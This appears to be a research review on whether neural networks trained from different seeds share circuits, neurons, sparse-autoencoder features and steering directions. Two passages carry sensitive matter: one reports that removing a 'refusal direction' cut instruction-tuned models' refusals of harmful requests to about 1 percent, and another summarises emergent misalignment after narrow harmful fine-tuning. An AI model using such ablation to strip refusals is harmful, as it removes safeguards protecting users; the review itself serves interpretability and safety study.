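| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at 0.9 | Size at 0.95 | Smallest set at 0.9 |
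|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

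At a threshold of 0.9, GPT-2 Small needs three heads and each Mistral model needs two. This difference can't be attributed to the seed, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 Small on different text and the Mistral models scale their attention scores differently in each layer. The five Mistral models differ only in seed, and their circuit sizes vary at the stricter threshold of 0.95, where three models need two heads and the other two need three.

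The last column also contains evidence of convergence. In each Mistral model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads exceeds 0.9, and it always consists of one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. The layers of these heads vary less across the five runs than those of the 1-back heads did across Trott's smallest models.

The heads' layers may suggest that the models split the task in a similar way. In the circuit researchers have described for GPT-2 Small, some heads in layers 7 and 8 steer later heads away from the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 and 10 copy the other name to the output. GPT-2 Small's smallest set consists of three heads of the first kind. The Mistral pairs could each combine one head of each kind, but their layers alone don't prove this.

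### Why circuit size is not the same as algorithm

A difference in circuit size can result from the choice of threshold. With two heads, seeds 49 and 343 barely exceed the 0.9 threshold. At 0.91, both would need three heads and GPT-2 Small would need four.

Circuit size also changes within a single training run. He and colleagues examined saved copies of the seed 21 model from the second half of its training. Between 200,000 and 400,000 steps, the success rate of its best pair ranged from 93.7 to 96.3 percent, so its circuit size at the 0.95 threshold went from two to three and back to two. Task accuracy stayed between 98.5 and 99.2 percent. At this threshold, circuit size varies no more between seeds than between saved copies of this one model.

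Two models can use the same algorithm even if the difference in their circuit sizes is large and lasting. Suppose several heads each add to the score of the right name, and the model's answer switches once the overwritten heads supply more than half of the total. If three heads supply 40, 40 and 20 percent, overwriting any two switches the answer. If four heads supply 25 percent each, three must be overwritten. Both models add up the same kind of contribution, but the second spreads it across more heads. The max network with a split hidden unit was a simpler case of this.

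The size of a circuit shows how concentrated the decisive information is, but circuits of the same size don't necessarily share an algorithm. Knowing the concentration helps in planning an intervention. For example, overwriting the best pair of heads changes the answer 97.5 percent of the time in the seed 81 model but only 46.6 percent in GPT-2 Small.

### How often ordinary readouts go wrong

He and colleagues tried every candidate on every pair, so they could calculate exact success rates for their set of prompts. Researchers usually estimate the rates from a batch of prompts and check whether any set of heads clears the threshold. To see how often this goes wrong, He and colleagues placed the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true rate, which made the claim "some set of this size is enough" false. The usual method accepted the claim 38 percent of the time with 100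 prompts and 16 percent with 2,000.

The cause is the selection of one circuit from many candidates. The 14 heads give 470 possible circuits of up to three heads. When a researcher tests them all on the same prompts and keeps the best, the chosen circuit has often scored well on those prompts by chance. Two seeds could therefore seem to have circuits of different sizes when only the sample of prompts differs. This adds to the instability of the methods for finding circuits.

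He et al. propose a test that adds up evidence after every intervention. It accepts a claim only when the evidence, averaged over all candidate sets, reaches 20 to 1, which limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 5 percent. In 3,600 trials with false claims about the six language models, it never accepted one.

The number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, so the test needs far more to confirm a borderline circuit than one that clearly passes. The best pair in the seed 81 model clears 0.9 by 7.5 percentage points, and the test typically needed 391 interventions. The best pair in the seed 343 model clears it by about half a point, roughly a fourteenth of that distance, and the test needed 72,728.

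### Circuits and refusal in instruction-tuned models

He and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models, which are models trained further to follow requests. They came from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families and had between 0.36 billion and 7.6 billion parameters, small by current commercial standards. The tasks were indirect-object identification, naming a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions, although not every model did all three.

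For each combination of model and task, He and colleagues searched for small sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot run. Before the main test, they wrote down what they would claim and how many interventions they expected to need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, and 89 percent of these took a number of interventions within the predicted range. All three failures involved the smallest model at a threshold of 0.98, where the true success rates were too close to the threshold to settle the claims within the budget.

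These claims are that a certain number of heads is enough. Showing that fewer would not be enough requires showing that every smaller set fails, and ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. He and colleagues could determine the exact circuit size at 0.9 in six of the 16 combinations. For naming capitals, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters needed exactly three heads, while the one with 1.5 billion needed exactly two. All three models were almost perfectly accurate. Because they differ in size as well as seed, the result can't isolate the seed's effect, but it does show that circuit size need not rise or fall steadily with model size.

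The models were more alike in how they refuse harmful requests. Earlier researchers had reported that refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream. To look for such directions, He and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones, at many layers and positions. They then removed one candidate direction from the residual stream throughout the model.

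Before the removal, five of the seven models refused 65 to 91 percent of harmful requests. Afterward, none of them refused more than 1.4 percent of 572 such requests. Adding a direction of this kind made the models refuse between 94.5 and 99.8 percent of harmless requests. He and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if one of 23 phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 12 tokens. The figures therefore don't measure whether the models went on to give harmful help.

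For each of five models, He and colleagues computed a separate direction that removed refusals. It came from about halfway through each of the four Qwen models and about a third of the way through Granite. All five models have a direction with the same function, though the four Qwen models may share much of their training. The results don't show that a direction found in one model would work in another, even one that differs only in seed.

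## Neurons, features and steering directions across runs

Two models can each have a direction that produces the same effect, but whether one model's direction works in the other depends on how each model arranges its activations. Researchers compare these arrangements at three levels. Some match single neurons, the units of a network's ordinary layers. Some match features that a separate tool extracts from the activations. Others compare whole activation spaces, for example by checking whether the same inputs lie close together in both models. The same two models can look almost unrelated at one level and very similar at another.

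### Single neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained the same image classifier from four random seeds. The four networks were about equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84 percent. Li and colleagues recorded every unit's activations on the same images and correlated each unit with all the units in the same layer of another network. In the first layer, the best-matched units had correlations near 1 and the worst-matched ones only about 0.3. Matches were poorer in the middle of the network, and later work found the same pattern for attention heads.

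A unit without a counterpart doesn't have to carry information that the other network lacks. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six units to represent faces and another that uses five. One-to-one matching pairs the sixth unit with something almost unrelated, although both networks may represent the same range of faces. They concluded that groups of units often span the same subspace in different networks but divide it along different axes. (A subspace is a smaller space within a larger one, such as a plane in three dimensions.)

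Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked the same question about language models, including Mistral's five seeds each of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens of text. They then repeated the search among random mixtures of the neurons in each layer and subtracted the result:

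excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures).

If single neurons had no special status, a random mixture would match about as well as a neuron, and the excess would be near zero. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3 percent, met this threshold. The share was 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 Small.

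Most of these neurons are easy to interpret. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical text. Others lower the probability of a particular set of words, such as years. They are usually inactive but occasionally very active. A neuron with a good match in one of the other models generally had a good match in all of them.

The figure of 1 to 5 percent depends on a threshold that Gurnee and colleagues admit has no principled basis. As with attention patterns, matching activations don't show that two neurons have the same effect on the output. The models could also represent the same information despite the low figure, with the unmatched neurons mixing it differently, as Li and colleagues suspected for image classifiers.

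### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for features that are spread over many neurons. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that they train on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature strengths z, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of fixed directions:

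h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F + b.

Each direction d belongs to one feature, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately from few active features. A common type, TopK, limits the number of active features by keeping only the k largest strengths at each text position.

An autoencoder has its own seed, which sets its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only that seed. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. They paired the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both methods gave the same pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 percent of the features were shared. For autoencoders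 with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent.

In an extension of the Pythia experiment to nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of court cases, but its closest counterpart in another autoencoder responded to characters embedded in longer words. The overlap in features between seeds was smaller for larger autoencoders and grew with longer training.

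Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders trained on the same model weights, so these differences come from the autoencoders and not the model. If researchers train an autoencoder on each of two models and 40 percent of the features match, the models could still be identical inside, because two autoencoders trained on the same model may match no better. A fair comparison needs that same-model match rate as its baseline.

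Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that don't recur. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and up to 64 active at once. For each feature in one autoencoder, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average was about 75 percent. About 52 percent of the features were stable, recurring in at least 95 percent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 percent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 percent. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the model, layer and number of features were different, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

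Unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details, such as word fragments and punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of features and measured how well the model still predicted text. To compensate for the lower activity of unstable features, they deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Deleting the unstable features still harmed the model's predictions much less.

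Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features were concentrated in much the same part of the activation space from seed to seed. The autoencoders apparently divided that part along different axes, as the image classifiers of 2015 had done with their units. To test this explanation, they made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a common plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane equally well.

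In GPT-2, the shared region is far larger than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, it takes up 59 to 65 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for the stable features. Any two regions of that size overlap considerably by chance. The researchers got better evidence by training a simple classifier to recognize unstable features from their directions in one autoencoder. It worked almost as well on directions from another. They don't claim that all unstable features arise in this way.

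Some of the instability also comes from the type of autoencoder. An older type, which penalizes the total strength of the active features instead of fixing their number, had only 0.3 percent unstable features at a similar level of activity. But it reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83 percent of their variance instead of 89 percent. More training made TopK autoencoders more stable, but about 8 percent of their features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

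### The same features in a rotated space

In an ordinary layer, the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so the units can be reordered but not freely mixed without changing the output. The residual stream of a language model has no such units. If the model's normalization treats all directions alike, one can rotate the whole space and adjust all the weights that read from it or write to it, and the output stays the same. Two such models trained from different seeds therefore need not represent a property along the same direction.

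Suppose two models represent the sentiment and formality of a text in a two-dimensional residual stream. Model 1 has positive sentiment along (1, 0) and formality along (0, 1). Model 2 has the same directions rotated 90° counterclockwise, so positive sentiment is along (0, 1) and formality is along (−1, 0). A text with a sentiment of 3 and a formality of 1 is at (3, 1) in model 1 and at (−1, 3) in model 2.

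A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Adding (2, 0) in model 1 raises sentiment from 3 to 5. In model 2, the same vector moves the text from (−1, 3) to (1, 3), which leaves sentiment at 3 and lowers formality from 1 to −1. If we turn the vector by 90°, it becomes (0, 2) and moves the text to (−1, 5), which raises sentiment to 5 and leaves formality at 1.

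A linear probe, which reads a property off the activations along a fixed direction, fails in the same way. The sentiment probe from model 1 reads the first coordinate. In model 2 that coordinate holds formality with its sign reversed, so the probe returns −1 for this text. The rotated probe reads the second coordinate and correctly returns 3.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, claims that separately trained transformers really differ in this way. On this view, two seeds learn the same features up to a rotation of the residual stream. The test has three steps:

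1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one seed and apply it directly to those of another.
2. Run both models on the same text and find the rotation R that brings the second model's activations as close as possible to the first's.
3. Rotate the second model's activations by R and apply the autoencoder again.

The second step finds the rotation R that minimizes ‖A₂R − A₁‖, where the rows of A₁ and A₂ are the centered activations of the two models. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. A steering vector or probe from the first model would need the reverse rotation to work in the second.

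McCann first used two-layer transformers with about 104,000 parameters. They were trained on strings of three kinds of brackets to output how deeply the brackets are nested and whether the string is still valid. The five models, each trained from a different seed, shared frozen input and output weights. The larger test used nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds, which shared no weights. In the table, explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse than that.

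| | Bracket models | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the residual stream | 64 | 512 |
| Distance of R from no rotation | 9.4 to 10.7 | 31.99 on average |
| Distance expected for a random rotation | 11.31 | 32.00 |
| Explained variance, applied directly | negative at every internal site | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature strengths, applied directly | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
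| Correlation of feature strengths after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The expected distance follows from the identity ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·tr(R), where d is the number of dimensions. The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so the distance is about √(2d), or 32 for Pythia-70m. Five more bracket models, which shared no weights, gave similar reconstruction results and distances closer to the value expected for a random rotation.

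The randomness of R is good evidence that two seeds have no common coordinates, but not that they share features, because the best rotation between two unrelated sets of activations could look just as random. The recovery in explained variance is also weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In the bracket models, McCann fed the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the autoencoder explained 94 to 98 percent of the noise's variance. An autoencoder may therefore reconstruct the rotated activations well just because they have the right mean and covariance.

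The correlation of feature strengths is a stricter test because it measures whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, rotation raised the share of features with a correlation above 0.5 from at most 8 percent to between 15 and 51 percent, depending on the site. But at most sites, more than half of the features still had no close match. McCann concludes that rotation explains most of the difference between seeds. These figures support the weaker claim that it explains much of the difference in overall geometry and a smaller part of the difference in individual features.

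McCann also reports that decoder directions from different seeds matched without any rotation. At intermediate layers of Pythia-70m, the best match had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation of the residual stream between seeds, because features that rotate with it should not match until they are rotated back. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a direction among 4,096 random ones has a cosine of only about 0.16. The directions may have matched because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and kept many of their initial directions. Paulo and Belrose raise this problem about Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders, which all started from the same seed. They think another team's success in matching features between layers probably depended on the shared seed.

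Even a perfect match after rotation would not prove that two models have the same mechanism. McCann aligned the weights of the bracket models as well as possible, then used the effect of deleting each of ten components in one seed to predict the effects in another. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69.

### Do models converge on one representation?

The third level of comparison does not involve directions. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their architectures, training goals and types of data differ. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive. They reason that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, and that larger models are more likely to be able to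 form the best one.

To compare two models, they find the k nearest neighbors of each input in both and calculate how many neighbors the two sets have in common:

overlap = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbors) / k.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had internal representations more similar to one another. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more a caption's nearest neighbors in that model matched its picture's nearest neighbors in a vision model.

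A rotation doesn't change distances, so each point keeps the same neighbors. In the sentiment example, the two models' neighbors overlap perfectly, even though a steering vector from one model fails in the other. CKA, the measure by which the residual stream appeared more stable across seeds than attention heads, is also unaffected by rotations. Convergence in this sense is therefore compatible with McCann's results and doesn't mean that directions can be moved between models unchanged.

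Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that larger models can appear more similar by chance. The CKA score expected by chance grows with the width of the models relative to the number of inputs. The neighbor overlap expected for unrelated models does not depend on width and is k/(n − 1) for k neighbors and n inputs, or about 1 percent with 10 neighbors and 1,000 inputs. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which raises the best score expected by chance.

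To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model many times, recalculated the score each time, and rescaled the real score against the results. After this correction, the trend toward convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Significant neighbor overlap between vision and language models remained, but the distances between neighbors did not converge. They therefore limit the hypothesis to local neighborhoods.

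Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this. They found that applying the correction to the best score over many layers can itself remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared language models at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. They consider global convergence an open question.

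Shi and colleagues also explain why studies of the same models can reach opposite conclusions. If one model stretches all distances unevenly but preserves their order, each input keeps the same neighbors, but CKA falls. The comparison also becomes finer if the test set grows while the number of neighbors stays at ten, because those neighbors lie closer to each input. Shi and colleagues say this explains at least part of the drop in overlap that Koepke and colleagues (2026) reported for large test sets.

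A high similarity score may also have little to do with training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models had an average CKA of 0.864, while trained ones had only 0.612. The similarity between untrained models can only come from their architecture and inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise argues that similarity depends on the test data as well as the models, and notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

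*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures of this kind record which activations vary together, which doesn't settle what they represent. If an internal state becomes active for dogs and sometimes for foxes, it could represent dogs and sometimes activate in error, or it could represent "dog or fox". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It would remain for both models even if their activations showed exactly the same similarities between inputs.

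### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

In practice, it matters whether a steering direction works in another model unchanged, works after a mapping, or has to be found again. He et al., for example, found a separate refusal direction in each model.

McCann transferred steering vectors between seeds without rotating them. In the bracket models, a vector that shifts the reported nesting depth worked about as well in other seeds as in its own. McCann attributes this to the frozen output weights, which force every seed to represent depth along the same direction at the output. A vector that suppresses the signal for an invalid string needed about four times the dose to work in other seeds. A third vector, which amplifies the signal for closing brackets, had no effect in its own model at a low dose but reduced accuracy in the others by 18 percentage points.

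McCann tested three vectors, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, across Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. None transferred unchanged, and they altered the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but KL divergence, the measure used, is never negative and shows only how much the predictions changed, so we can't tell whether the vectors reversed the intended effect.

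The paper's abstract states that a rotation transfers steering vectors between models, but the experiments test only unrotated steering vectors, which fail to transfer. The experiments also show that a rotation repairs reconstruction by autoencoders. Rotation is a plausible remedy for both steering vectors and probes. McCann expects rotated probes to transfer but has not tested any.

Mappings between networks have worked for other purposes. Huh and colleagues describe how Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) used a learned linear map to connect the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, and the combined network performed well. Moschella and colleagues (2022) replaced the learned map with similarities between inputs, which a rotation leaves unchanged. This let them combine an encoder trained on English with a decoder trained on French. McCann reports that Chen and colleagues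 (2025) used a learned map to transfer autoencoder weights between language models of different sizes.

Directions are more likely to transfer unchanged between fine-tuned versions of one model, because these versions start with the same weights and therefore the same coordinates. McCann cites Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that autoencoders carry over from a base model to its chat version with only light retraining. But long training can rotate the residual stream even within one run. An autoencoder for Pythia-70m at step 3,000 failed on the same model at step 143,000, where its explained variance was −0.86. A rotation raised this to 0.73.

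Emergent misalignment is another case with a common starting point. A model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, begins to behave badly on unrelated topics too. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for this behavior in one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Removing the same direction from other versions, including some fine-tuned on different data, largely suppressed their misaligned answers. The direction transferred without any mapping between models. But all the versions came from one pretrained model, so we can't tell from this result whether the direction would work in a model pretrained from another seed.

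## Deciding whether two networks share a mechanism

Every comparison of heads, circuits or features depends on a method for picking out part of a network and a standard for when two parts count as the same. Two models may seem to differ only because the method picked out different parts in each. Researchers who agree on all the measurements may still disagree about whether the models share a mechanism, because they use different standards.

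### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations fit a single network. They trained a network on XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough to check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit alone, with all other units and connections removed, and 85 circuits gave the correct XOR output for every input.

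They then tried to read every unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A unit can often be read in several ways. Suppose its activation is 0 for the inputs (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). The unit computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", but AND if we count only 2 as "on". On average, a circuit had 535.8 complete readings in which all the gates fitted together, or about 45,500 for the whole network.

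Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They counted 56 ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". They tested two of the 56. For each, they found ways to match the algorithm's intermediate values to groups of units so that the network responded to every intervention as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such matches across the two algorithms.

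When the team widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match to an algorithm. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports more equivalent circuits in wider networks, and only a weak link between sparse weights and a unique circuit.

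These counts somewhat overstate the problem. A correct circuit stays correct if we add a connection that doesn't change its answers, so many of the 85 may be near-copies. XOR also has only four inputs, which is too small a test to rule out many explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. A language task has far more inputs and should rule out more explanations, but a language model also has far more components that could form one.

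Finding different circuits in two networks trained from different seeds doesn't prove that the networks differ. Each network may contain both circuits, and the search may have reported only one of them in each case.

### How much circuits vary within one language model

Nobody can list all the circuits of a language model, so researchers use automatic methods that return one. A common kind gives every connection a score for each prompt:

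score = output with the connection's activation taken from an altered prompt − output on the original prompt.

The method averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest effects. To save time, most methods estimate the scores from gradients instead of testing each connection.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the exact scores of a typical connection had a standard deviation across prompts of about half their mean. With gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The researchers then drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts and extracted a circuit from each. They compared circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.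 The overlap averaged 0.561 over three tasks and three models, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72 percent of their connections.

Circuits overlapped more when the prompts were changed more thoroughly than by resampling. The average overlap was 0.790 for newly generated prompts and 0.799 for reworded ones. This may be partly because resampling repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37 percent of the originals, so each sample contains less information. The averages also cover different tasks, because the team did not reword the prompts for subject-verb agreement.

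The method's settings also mattered. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, one choice of settings produced a circuit that had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical one. The lowest overlap on indirect-object identification was 0.071, but this figure is less informative because every circuit for that task disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of inputs, so none explained the behavior well.

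ACDC, a widely used method for finding circuits, removes connections one by one, and the order can change which circuit it finds. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC returned substantially different circuits for the same model and settings when only the order of the attention heads within each layer changed.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two scoring methods on five language models and six tasks. For the same model and task, the two methods produced circuits of heads and feedforward blocks with an overlap of only 0.23. With one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Judging by these numbers alone, the choice of method seems to affect the circuit more than the choice of task.

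### Different circuits, same function

The circuit that a method finds can change with the prompts because the model handles them differently, or because several circuits do the same job and the method picks one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart. The models had to copy a token that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The researchers built five sets of prompts from rarer or more common tokens and ran the circuit-finding method ACDC three times on each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

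The circuits seemed to specialize by token frequency, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with rare and common tokens, and the model could use activations from either.

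A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. Deleting components confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. For the Pythia models, the tests could have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. The tests also didn't cover specialization at particular text positions or in features within a component.

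*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about wording. It scores 1,000 samples of one task in several templates and finds little overlap between the templates' circuits. Its abstract concludes that no comprehensive circuit for a task can exist, since the same task can appear in countless templates. Wording may well affect a model more than token frequency does, but low overlap alone can't establish this, because Makou and colleagues found low overlap between circuits that were interchangeable. The paper would also need to test each template's circuit on the other templates.

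The result of such a test also depends on which connections researchers keep. Many keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the circuit-finding method rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. Two circuits tested this way can both appear to work because of connections that belong to neither.

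### What exactly is being compared

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that a high overlap can be as misleading as a low one. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75 percent of the weights had to be zero. They took the ten highest-scoring attention heads from each model's circuits.

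The average overlap of 0.666 between the two sets of heads is weak evidence of a shared circuit, because it came mostly from how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the program ranked tied heads by their number, so it could pick heads with the same numbers in both models just because of the numbering. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were unchanged. Groups of connections overlapped at 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random groups chosen with the same scores.

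They also extracted circuits repeatedly from one model, and these overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80 for groups of connections. In the sparse model, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap of 0.8 can therefore mean near-perfect recovery of a small circuit, or little more than chance if the circuit includes most of the available connections.

| What changed while the model stayed the same | Overlap | Source |
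|---|---|---|
| Sample of prompts | 0.561 | Méloux and colleagues |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | Méloux and colleagues |
| Wording of prompts | 0.799 | Méloux and colleagues |
| Scoring method, heads and blocks | 0.23 | Li and Subramani |
| Scoring method, single neurons | 0.16 | Li and Subramani |
| Nothing but the extraction run | 0.78–0.80 | Sheng and Fu |

The rows come from different models and methods, so their order means little. Each row lists a difference that someone carelessly comparing two seeds could mistake for an effect of the seed.

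### The control that a comparison of seeds needs

To show that the seed made a difference, researchers have to extract several circuits from each model and calculate two averages. One is the overlap between circuits from the same model, and the other is the overlap between circuits from different models:

effect of the seed = overlap within models − overlap between models.

Suppose circuits from the same model have an overlap of 0.56, and circuits from models trained with different seeds have an overlap of 0.52. Changing the seed lowered the overlap by only 0.04, but someone who saw only the 0.52 might report that almost half of the circuit changes with the seed. If random circuits of the same size have an overlap of 0.50, even the same-model overlap is close to chance, and the method is too noisy to compare seeds.

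Attention heads have no common numbering across seeds, so researchers must match them before calculating an overlap. Choosing the best match among many candidates raises the overlap by chance. The within-model comparison should therefore include the same matching step, even though the right matches are already known there.

Paulo and Belrose trained several autoencoders on one model, which provides this kind of baseline for features. The copies that He and colleagues saved from a single training run provide one for circuit size. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled sets of prompts. They describe this threshold as tentative, and their own average was only 0.561.

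Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to reduce the variation within a model. Their procedure works with any method for finding circuits:

1. Delete each example from the data with a fixed probability p, and extract a circuit from the rest.
2. Repeat this many times, usually 1,000.
3. Keep the components that appear in more than a share τ of the circuits, and leave out those that the runs don't agree on.

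With 99.9 percent confidence, the resulting circuit stays the same after any r changes to the data, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example and

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

The main image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula then gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Larger data sets allow guarantees that cover up to 59 changes. On three language tasks, the certified circuits in GPT-2 Small had 38 to 75 percent fewer connections than the ordinary ones and were just as accurate.

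The guarantee covers only changes to the data. A different scoring method may produce a different certified circuit for the same model, and a program that breaks ties by head number would appear very stable. Certified circuits, like He and colleagues' certificates for circuit size, remove one source of false differences between seeds, but researchers still have to decide when two circuits count as the same.

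### Causal abstraction

One answer is that two networks share a mechanism if both carry out the same algorithm. Causal abstraction makes this precise. It describes the algorithm as a set of variables that depend on one another, and matches each variable to part of the network's activations. The network realizes the algorithm if interventions on the two always have matching effects. In the usual test, researchers take a base input and a donor input and check whether

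algorithm on the base, with one variable set to its donor value = network on the base, with the matching activations set to their donor values.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction. He and colleagues used the same kind of swap in their experiments with indirect-object identification, but they checked only whether the answer switched.

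For example, the first of the networks that compute max(a, b) uses an algorithm that finds the excess of b over a, if any, and adds it to a. With (3, 5) as the base and (1, 9) as the donor, the excess is 2 for the base and 8 for the donor. If the donor's excess replaces the base's, the algorithm gives 3 + 8 = 11.

| Network | Activations overwritten | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a + ReLU(b − a) | Its only hidden unit | 11 |
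| The same, with the unit split into two halves | One half | 8 |
| The same, with the unit split into two halves | Both halves | 11 |
| Midpoint plus half the distance | ReLU(b − a) | 8 |

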